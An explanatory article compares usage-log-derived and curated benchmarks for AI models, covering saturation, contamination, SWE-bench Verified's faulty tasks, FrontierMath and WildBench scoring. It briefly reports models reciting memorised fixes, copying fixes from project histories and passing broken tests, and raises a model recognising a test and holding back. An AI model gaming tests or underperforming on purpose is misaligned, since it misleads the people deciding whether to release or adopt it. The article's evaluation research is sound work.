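# Evaluating AI models with real usage logs or with curated test problems

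## What usage logs and curated tests each sample

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which developers, buyers and governments use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have been curated benchmarks, for which people wrote or picked problems that an answer key or a program could score. Examples include contest mathematics, exam questions and bug reports with a known fix. Since about 2024, researchers and companies have also built usage-derived evaluations, which take their tasks from usage logs, either verbatim or rewritten. These logs are stored records of what users sent a deployed AI system and what it answered or did.

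Both kinds of test inform the same decisions, chiefly whether to release a model and which one to adopt, and people often have to decide before anyone has seen the model in wide use. The practical question is therefore which kind better predicts how a model will behave once people use it. Logs contain real requests, but a log-based test, like a curated one, is a sample with gaps. A curated test can also cover things that users seldom ask for but that matter a great deal when they do.

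### What a benchmark consists of

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names the parts of an evaluation. A task is one problem with defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and testers often run several because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader scores the attempt. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, files and limits during a task. It matters most for agents, which are models that work through many steps and act on files or websites, and an agent's score depends on both the model and the harness.

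The grader can be a program, another model or a person. A verifier is a program that uses fixed rules to check whether the model completed the task. It is fast and repeatable, but it can fail a good answer that its author did not foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem after finding a loophole in the booking policy that got the user a better result. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. It can grade essays and open-ended advice, but its verdicts can change between runs and have to be checked against human grades. Expert human grading remains the standard, but it is slow and expensive.

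The choice of grader affects the choice of tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automated grading draws evaluators towards what a machine can score easily, at the expense of what they want to know.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard with the statistical noise in their scores, and rates it high or very high on 29 of 60 benchmarks. Saturation can be good news if the test was sound and the models have mastered the task. Benchmarks can also be contaminated,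 which means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out.

Even a fresh and uncontaminated test can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or behaviour its builders say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

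Representativeness is a separate property: how closely the mix of tasks in a test matches the mix of requests in a stated population of use. The population needs stating because there is no single "real use". A test can match what one firm's engineers ask and be far from what students ask. One way to put a number on the match is to sort the test's tasks and the logged requests into the same categories and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares. If P and Q are the shares and M is their midpoint, then

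JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no category in common.

How closely two sets of tasks appear to match depends on the categories used to compare them. Coding tasks can cover the same topics but be written very differently. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 requests that users had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from two curated coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% were sparse, like "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with 7% of the benchmark statements. *RealSWE* infers that the benchmarks probably overstate how well models code in practice, which is plausible because a fuller description leaves less to guess.

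### Where tasks come from

Test builders have four sources of tasks: curated problems, experts' imitations of real work, usage logs, and simulated users.

Curated problems dominate because a benchmark has to be scorable, according to *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an alternative built from requests to a scientific AI agent. Curated problems also take few resources to run. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every objective.

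Experts can write test problems that resemble real work more closely without using anyone's records. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) bases its tasks for 44 occupations on the representative work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience.

Usage logs contain what people actually typed, which is repetitive. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's internal traffic in which most requests came from templates, with only small fragments changed. A uniform random sample preserved the true mix of services but also kept the near-duplicates. Methods that sampled for variety reduced the near-duplicates but distorted that mix. Anyone who builds a test from logs has to decide how to balance variety against the true mix, and that decision affects the score.

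Simulated users are language models that play the part of the customer. They make long conversations easy to stage, but the evidence suggests they are not very realistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail customers. The agent and the scoring were the same for both. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and changed course without complaint after agent mistakes that a person would have objected to. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of humans compared with another scored 92.7. Stronger models were not reliably better at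 the role.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on the retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Swapping the model behind the simulated user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with real users, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a tester cannot correct the score by subtracting a constant.

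### Two averages, two winners

Suppose a product's requests are 80% writing and 20% mathematics. Model A succeeds on 90% of the writing requests and 50% of the mathematics requests. Model B succeeds on 70% of the writing requests and 95% of the mathematics requests.

| | Writing | Mathematics | Weighted by use | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 82% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 95% | 75% | 82.5% |

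Weighted by use, A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 and B scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75. With equal weights, B wins by 12.5 points. Both weightings are valid. The use-weighted score estimates what share of this product's requests each model would handle, while the equal-weight score shows which model is stronger across the two subjects, regardless of how often people ask about each. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark rebuilt from work sessions with an AI agent called OpenClaw, defines the use-weighted score for any number of categories as the sum of the model's success rate in each category multiplied by that category's share of deployed sessions.

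The models' ranking reverses when writing falls below about 69% of requests, so a forecast that was right for one product can be wrong for a similar one, or for the same product a year later. The 80/20 and 50/50 mixes are only 0.07 apart on the Jensen–Shannon scale, so a test can be close to real use and still rank the wrong model first if the models' strengths differ enough.

Weighting scores by usage also hides failures on rare requests. If one request in 10,000 concerns something dangerous, a model that mishandles all of them loses only 0.01 percentage points. This is a serious defect for safety evaluation, and a reason to keep constructed tests that deliberately include rare requests.

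### From all use to a log-based test

Several selections stand between everything people do with AI and the score on a log-based test, and each can shift the mix.

Usage logs cover only the people who use the product. The sessions behind *RealClawBench* all came from employees of the organisation that ran the system, so they reflect one workforce. Users' experience with a model plausibly shapes the logs too, because people stop asking for what it does badly. An old model's logs may therefore contain few of the requests people will make of a better one.

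The builders can then use only the records that law, contracts and consent allow. If an organisation does not share its logs, the sample leaves out its staff's questions.

The builders then remove duplicates and private material, and often select for hard tasks. According to Brueckner and colleagues, WildBench contains 1,024 challenging tasks selected from more than a million chat logs. Arena-Hard's builders also looked for hard prompts, so both sets lean towards the more difficult things people ask. For *K-Bench*, the builders instead drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 and kept the 178 that all nine models under test ran to completion, because some models refuse some requests on safety grounds. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes refusals, so the results cannot show how often a scientist would meet one.

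Last, someone has to grade the answers. Lv and colleagues required a verifier for every task, which excluded tasks that depend on taste or subjective judgment. By the end of the whole process, 281 tasks remained from 76,155 sessions in which the agent used tools. Brueckner and colleagues kept requests that have no answer key and used three model judges to score the answers, which leaves less doubt about whether the tasks represent real use but more about whether the grades are right.

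Selecting requests from usage logs biases an evaluation only if models handle the dropped requests better or worse than the ones that remain. A few hundred well-chosen tasks can represent a great many sessions. But the reasons for dropping a request, such as its vagueness, its dependence on a private service, or the lack of a clear right answer, may also make it hard for a model. Builders of curated benchmarks start with tasks they can grade and then have to argue that those tasks represent real use.

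### How 445 benchmarks chose their tasks

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark builders make that argument well. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six machine-learning and language-processing conferences, none later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, and how its builders sampled the tasks and scored the answers. Agreement was moderate on a sample of 46 papers that got a second review (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the percentages are somewhat uncertain.

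Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a plain-language request. About 32% used partly real tasks, such as shopping requests collected from real people but carried out on a mock website. Tasks that stand in for real ones, such as exam-style science questions, appeared in 37%, and constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe, appeared in 41%. These groups overlap because one benchmark can use several kinds of task, but 28.5% used only constructed tasks.

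Much of the material was reused. While 43% of the benchmarks included newly handwritten items, almost as many reused items from earlier benchmarks, 38% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 31% included items generated by a language model. Only 17% used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks, while 12% relied entirely on whatever dataset was easy to get and another 27% did so in part. Convenience also shaped the scoring, with 81% relying at least partly on exact matching against an answer key and 17% using a model judge.

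The review describes the older academic tradition, because it leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review and its cut-off predates the log-based agent tests of 2026. It does include one count that bears directly on forecasting, of papers that compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, for example a model's medical exam scores against its usefulness to doctors in practice. Twenty-three papers, about 5%, made such a comparison. The reviewers classed another 119 benchmarks as realistic in themselves, and for 308 they recorded no comparison.

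## Curated tests: AIME and SWE-bench Verified

AIME, a set of contest mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes in open-source software, are two of the best-known curated benchmarks. Both separated strong models from weak ones for a while but no longer do. Models now answer nearly every AIME problem correctly. SWE-bench Verified had more serious problems, as many of its tasks turned out to be faulty and models had seen some of the answers in training.

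### How the two tests work

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour contest of 15 problems for US high-school students who did well in an earlier round. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it, and a random guess is right about once in a thousand tries. Vals AI, a company that tests models, used the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025 for its *AIME* leaderboard. Each model had to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, and a program checked that answer against the answer key. Because 60 problems is a small number, Vals AI ran every model on them eight times and averaged the results.

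The test is cheap to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used about 10,700 tokens (the word fragments companies bill for) per answer. At $12 per million tokens, all 480 answers cost roughly $60. Outsiders can also repeat the test with *AIME 2026*, a public program that runs the 30 problems of the 2026 contest and marks the answers by numerical match.

For a time, the results were also informative. On Vals AI's 60 problems, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14%, OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 71%, and GPT-5.2 scored 97%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% without extended reasoning and 95% with it. The median human contestant solves between 4 and 6 of the 15 problems on each exam. Because the problems and the marking stayed the same, the differences between scores must come from the models and their settings, except where newer models had trained on some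 of the answers.

An answer key checks only the final answer, though. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, reports that the best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on that contest, which asks for full proofs. So for a while, a high AIME score was poor evidence that a model could write a proof. Models have since improved at proofs, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 Olympiad.

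SWE-bench needs a more complex verifier because a bug can have many correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the tasks work. Each task pairs a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the code change that resolved it. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and is run again to check that the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

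The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three engineers per task, and throw out those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this review.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its use

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of these tasks.

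Most often, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One task from the pylint project asks for support for Python's type hints, but its tests import a function named get_annotation, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests cover work outside the description. A task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

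OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, so about 16% of the full 500 were close to impossible to pass honestly. The practical ceiling was therefore near 84%, and the leading score was already 80.9%. Above that ceiling, a model could improve mainly by guessing or remembering what the hidden tests required.

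Models had memorized some of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns per task to find details they could have learned only in training. Given a short phrase from one bug report, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

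Reciting a fix on request is weaker evidence than using it during a test. In OpenAI's best example of use during a test, the task's tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added overall, so the faulty tests are the stronger reason for retiring the benchmark.

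OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from public and private code. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, found that the most common fault was lenient tests, many of which barely checked the required work. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

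Pass rates on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those have tests so loose that half-finished work passes. A model might pass others by copying or by a lucky guess, and nobody can tell which from the score.

OpenAI attributes the faults to the original bug reports and tests, which developers wrote for colleagues, often during long discussions in which anyone could ask what was meant. Tests built from usage logs have a similar problem, since they also turn material that people produced for another purpose into graded tasks.

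### What saturation hides

AIME's problems were sound, but the test became too easy for the best models. The top 12 models on Vals AI's list score between 95.4% and 98.1%, a range of 13 answers out of 480. This narrow range could hide a real difference, since the lowest of the 12 makes more than twice as many mistakes as the highest, but 60 problems are too few to tell. For a score near 97%, chance in the selection of problems gives a standard error of up to √(0.97 × 0.03 / 60), or 2.2 points. Vals AI archived the test in April 2026 and no longer runs it on new models.

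A formula from educational testing, which Dekoninck and colleagues use for MathArena, helps to explain what goes wrong. The chance p that a model solves a problem is

p = σ(α(θ − d))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the problem's difficulty, α is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the top. A small gain in ability raises the score in proportion to αp(1 − p), which is 0.25α for a model that solves half the problems and only 0.029α for one that solves 97%. Random noise shrinks near the top as well, but more slowly. On balance, a test at 97% needs roughly nine times as many problems to detect the same difference in ability.

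### Refreshed, private and harder sets

One remedy is to keep adding new problems, as LiveBench does for general questions and LiveCodeBench for programming. MathArena retired AIME 2026 and a similar contest after GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both, and now takes its problems from new research papers. For its ArXivMath test, a language model reads recent papers and extracts questions that have a single answer, which a person then checks. A monthly edition costs about $100 in model use and a day of human work, and MathArena retires it after three months. BrokenArXiv asks models to prove a claim that a recent paper has refuted. ArXivLean asks for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Dekoninck and colleagues report these scores for autumn 2026:

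| Model | ArXivMath, October | BrokenArXiv, October | ArXivLean, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

The models' scores spread out again on the new problems, which also reveal differences that an AIME score would miss. Gemini 4 Argon beat Opus 5.5 at finding answers but did far worse on BrokenArXiv, where a model that always said it could not find a proof would score 66.7%. BrokenArXiv's builders know that every claim in it is false, a certainty that usage logs rarely offer, so a model judge can mark any claimed proof wrong without following the mathematics.

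Models score about the same on editions from before and after their release, which suggests that frequent renewal limits contamination. However, each edition is a different test, and the renewal has to continue indefinitely. MathArena made its questions harder in August 2026, but GPT-6.1 Sol still scored 96.5% on that month's ArXivMath. OpenAI's models also extract the questions, which could favour related models. A large bias seems unlikely, because across 28 models the ArXivMath scores correlate at 0.95 with scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, which human experts wrote.

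Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes 338 research-level problems, of which the organisation has published only 12. Keeping the rest secret stops them from leaking into training data by accident, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes and have to trust Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the original problems because of errors.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to much of it. When GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, the hardest, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems OpenAI had solutions for and 42% on the rest, while in Tier 4 the scores were 25% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison gives no sign that access helped, but with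 only 20 Tier 4 problems held back, it could have detected only a large effect.

Making the problems harder delays saturation, but lately not for long. Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% a few months later, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By September 12, AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

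The next step was to use problems that nobody had solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, in a single attempt with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models tested solved none. No solutions existed to leak when the set came out. The test will still become less reliable, because mathematicians and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI, and later models may have access to the solutions.

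None of these remedies makes a test more representative of real usage. Few users would ask about a very hard mathematics problem, even if it is new and secret.

### From the API to the chatbot

Testers usually run benchmarks through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. Most people instead use a chatbot on a website or in an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (September 2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested whether API scores carry over to chatbots.

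The researchers sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the web and to the closest matching models on the API. Six of the benchmarks were older tests of knowledge and reasoning, cut down to 858 informative questions. The other three covered social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers asked each question five times, always in a new chat, with memory off and web search disabled or discouraged. They sent each prompt to the web and the API within seconds of each other, so that a model update could not explain a difference in the answers.

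Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chatbot, and the gap ranged from 1.9 to 4.6 points across the seven systems. Some gaps on individual tests were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on the sycophancy test through the API than as a chatbot. The rankings also changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 between the two channels, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

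Much of that reshuffling is probably another effect of saturation, since a small disturbance can reorder systems that are nearly tied. On MMLU, an old general-knowledge test on which all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. On the factual reliability test, where scores ranged from 12% to 63%, it was 0.96.

The average drop is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API requests, but the average size of the gap, in either direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling settings did not close the gap either. The companies do not generally reveal which exact version of a model answers in the chatbot, so the cause could be the software around the model or a different model. For a buyer, the size of the gap may matter more than its cause. The 4.6-point gap for GPT-5.4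 Thinking is about as large as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the same benchmarks.

Replaying logged requests through an API would miss the same layers of the product, so this weakness is not specific to curated tests.

### Whether benchmarks contain the tasks people care about

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search tool for checking whether benchmarks cover an intended use. The user enters a use, such as "programming in Go", and a language model turns it into a few sample questions. The tool then searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks for those most similar to the questions, and a model judge removes obvious misfits.

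A model judged 89% of the top 20 results to be at least partly relevant for academic topics such as law, compared with 84% for broad skills such as creative writing and only 56% for concrete applications such as tips for winter gardening. The researchers derived the applications from a collection of real AI uses. A weak search method could also produce a low figure, but randomly drawn items show the same pattern, with 30% relevant to a given topic and under 5% to a given application. Benchmarks seem to contain plenty of material on exam subjects but little of what people ordinarily ask chatbots.

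Coverage can be uneven even within a popular subject. A search for "Go" matches far fewer items than one for "Python", so a general "coding" score may be mostly a Python score. SWE-bench Verified, for example, draws its problems from 12 Python projects.

Tests that appear to measure the same thing can also rank models differently. Models that ranked near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near the bottom when they had to complete passages on the same subject. The question format, rather than the models' knowledge, may explain the change. Someone choosing a model to answer questions about Hinduism still has no way of knowing which ranking to use.

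### Rare and dangerous abilities

A sample of ordinary use can miss rare requests. If one request in 10,000 requires a certain ability, a random sample of 200 logged sessions has a 2% chance of including one, and a tester would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. A company with millions of logs could search for the rare requests instead, so rarity alone does not make constructed tests necessary. The case for constructed tests is stronger for abilities that no released model has had, because old logs are likely to contain few requests for them and nobody outside the company has used the new model yet.

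The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, supports only part of this argument. Understanding AI reported in November 2026, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. The evidence is 17 million lines of Lean, which the Lean community certified as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof came from one expert's very unusual request, whose outcome a program could check, and not from a benchmark. A sample of everyday requests would hardly have predicted it, but it shows that real use can reveal an ability that no test had measured.

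A single success does not show how many other attempts failed or what they cost, so it cannot give a success rate. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge also guided the approach until late in the work. Adamczewski and Bloom had already argued that earlier AI solutions to open problems fell short of a systematic study. Their own test is much less spectacular, but it gives every model the same problems and budget, allows no human help, and counts failures.

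Developers need to know about a model's dangerous abilities before they release it. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Logs from older models could have supplied requests for help with hacking, but testing whether the new model's attacks work requires software with a flaw and a way to check whether the model got in. Someone has to set up such a test, and the result is reliable only if the model does not recognise the test and hold back.

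Evidence from constructed tests still has to be translated into a forecast of harm. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The evidence was enough to justify caution, but it did not settle how much attackers would gain from the model.

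That same month Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. A constructed test can show whether such safeguards stop a known attack. But the developer needs usage logs to estimate how often they interfere with a security engineer's harmless question, because that depends on what people ask.

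## Public chat requests: WildBench, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena

If curated benchmarks contain little of what people ordinarily ask chatbots, one remedy is to test models on real requests. Companies rarely publish their logs, so researchers ran their own chatbots and released the conversations. Two benchmarks from 2024, WildBench and Arena-Hard, turned such requests into tests. Both papers check their results against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on models' answers, so the case for these tests depends partly on what the votes measure.

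### Two public collections of chats

Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected *WildChat* (2024) by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their conversations. The first full release had about a million conversations, and the version that researchers used in 2026 has 4.8 million. The conversations include requests for essays, code, role play and data analysis, in dozens of languages.

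*LMSYS-Chat-1M*, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released in 2023, contains a million conversations with 25 models. Most of its users were visiting the Chatbot Arena website or a demo of Vicuna, an early open model, so a lot of them were probably trying out chatbots rather than relying on one.

Both collections drew on people who had heard of a free research service, so neither is a random sample of chatbot users. Because the users are anonymous, nobody can reweight the data to match a wider population.

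### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from the million WildChat conversations. They removed requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, and anything toxic or not in English. They also removed near-duplicates, using a program that measures how similar two requests are in meaning. Finally, they kept only the last conversation from each device so that no heavy user could dominate the test.

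These filters change which population the test represents. The real coding request quoted earlier, "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," has about eight tokens, so it would have been removed as too short. Keeping one conversation per device gives every user equal weight, but a company that wants to know what share of its traffic a model can handle would count every request.

The researchers next had GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rate the difficulty of each remaining task on a five-point scale, and dropped any task that all three rated easy or very easy. They then drew 1,500 tasks at random, keeping the mix of categories close to WildChat's. Human reviewers used summaries by GPT-4-Turbo to help them remove nonsensical requests, which left 1,024 tasks. The WildChat team agreed to keep these conversations out of its public data to prevent models from being trained on them.

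Some tasks include earlier turns of the conversation. The model under test receives these turns unchanged, including another model's replies, and answers the user's last message.

### How WildBench scores an answer

Most of these requests have no answer key, so GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers using a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklists, and the researchers reviewed them.

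In one task, a user wants an essay on how the G20 summit affects the global economy, trade, development and the role of young people. The essay has to be "beautiful and poetic", be longer than 1,200 words, and include plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. The checklist covers each of these demands and whether the essay has a clear structure. It covers whether there is a significant amount of data but not whether the data are correct, although the general scoring guide lists factual errors as a fault.

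WildBench has two scores. For the WB-Score, the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, and a formula turns the grade S into

S′ = 2 × (S − 5)

A borderline answer therefore gets 0, an essay graded 8 gets 6, and a perfect answer gets 10. The model's WB-Score is the average of these scores over all tasks.

For the WB-Reward, the judge compares the answer with those of three baseline models: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. The reward r is 1 if the answer is much better than the baseline's, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. For a model X, N tasks and baselines Y, the result is

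WB-Reward(X) = (1 / 3N) × Σ r(X, Y)

where the sum covers every task and baseline.

Model judges tend to prefer long answers, so WildBench adds a length penalty. If the winning answer is only slightly better and is more than K characters longer than the losing one, the result becomes a tie. Lin and colleagues found that K = 500 worked best. Suppose the judge reached these verdicts on the G20 essay:

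| Baseline | Verdict on the essay | Essay's length compared with the baseline's | Reward | Reward with K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Slightly worse | 200 characters shorter | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Slightly better | 700 characters longer | +0.5 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Much better | 900 characters longer | +1 | +1 |
| Average | | | +0.33 | +0.17 |

The penalty is crude because it can count against a response for length the user asked for. In English, 700 characters is a little over 100 words. If Haiku's essay had 1,150 words and the other had 1,260, only the longer one would meet the user's minimum, but the penalty would still cancel its narrow win.

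GPT-4o led the table in June 2024 with a WB-Reward of 35.7, where 100 would mean that a model did much better than every baseline on every task. That result is now out of date, and a 2024 judge would be a poor choice for today's models, which are much stronger than the judge.

### Arena-Hard and the choice of hard prompts

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes BenchBuilder, the method the Chatbot Arena team used to build Arena-Hard. The pipeline sorted 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts by topic into more than 4,000 clusters. A language model then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. The team kept 250 clusters with high average scores and drew two prompts from each, for a total of 500. A model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model.

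WildBench and Arena-Hard leave out easy requests because, as with the saturated AIME problems, models' results on them are too similar to tell the models apart. By its builders' measure, Arena-Hard separates models three times as well as MT-Bench, an earlier set of 80 handwritten questions.

But a score on only hard requests no longer estimates how often a model will succeed in use. Suppose two models do equally well on the easiest 60% of a product's requests, and one leads by 20 points on the rest. Its lead over all requests is only 8 points. A buyer who saw only the hard set might pay much more for a difference that few users would notice. The hard set would be the better guide for a buyer whose staff ask mostly hard questions.

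Choosing hard prompts can also change the mix of topics. WildBench corrects for this by matching WildChat's categories, but Arena-Hard does not, and more than 57% of its tasks involve coding and debugging, according to Lin and colleagues.

Whether that share is too high depends on whose requests the test should represent. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues studied about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming. Requests for practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80%, and by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. By contrast, computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations on Anthropic's Claude chatbot, according to the September 2025 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude.

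If tasks are divided only into coding and everything else, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from Arena-Hard is about 0.27 for ChatGPT use and about 0.03 for Claude use. These figures are rough because the three sources define coding differently, but the difference between them is large. A benchmark built from real requests can still have an unrealistic mix of tasks. Researchers wrote most of the tasks in the AlpacaEval benchmark themselves, but its share of coding tasks, 6%, is much closer to ChatGPT's than Arena-Hard's is.

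### What a 0.98 correlation shows

The main evidence that WildBench measures something useful is its agreement with Chatbot Arena. Lin and colleagues compared several automatic scores with Arena's ratings for hard English prompts from May 2024. They used 14 models that had results on every test, and also looked at the top six separately:

| Score | Correlation, top 6 models | Correlation, all 14 models |
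|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| WB-Score | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 0.89 | 0.95 |
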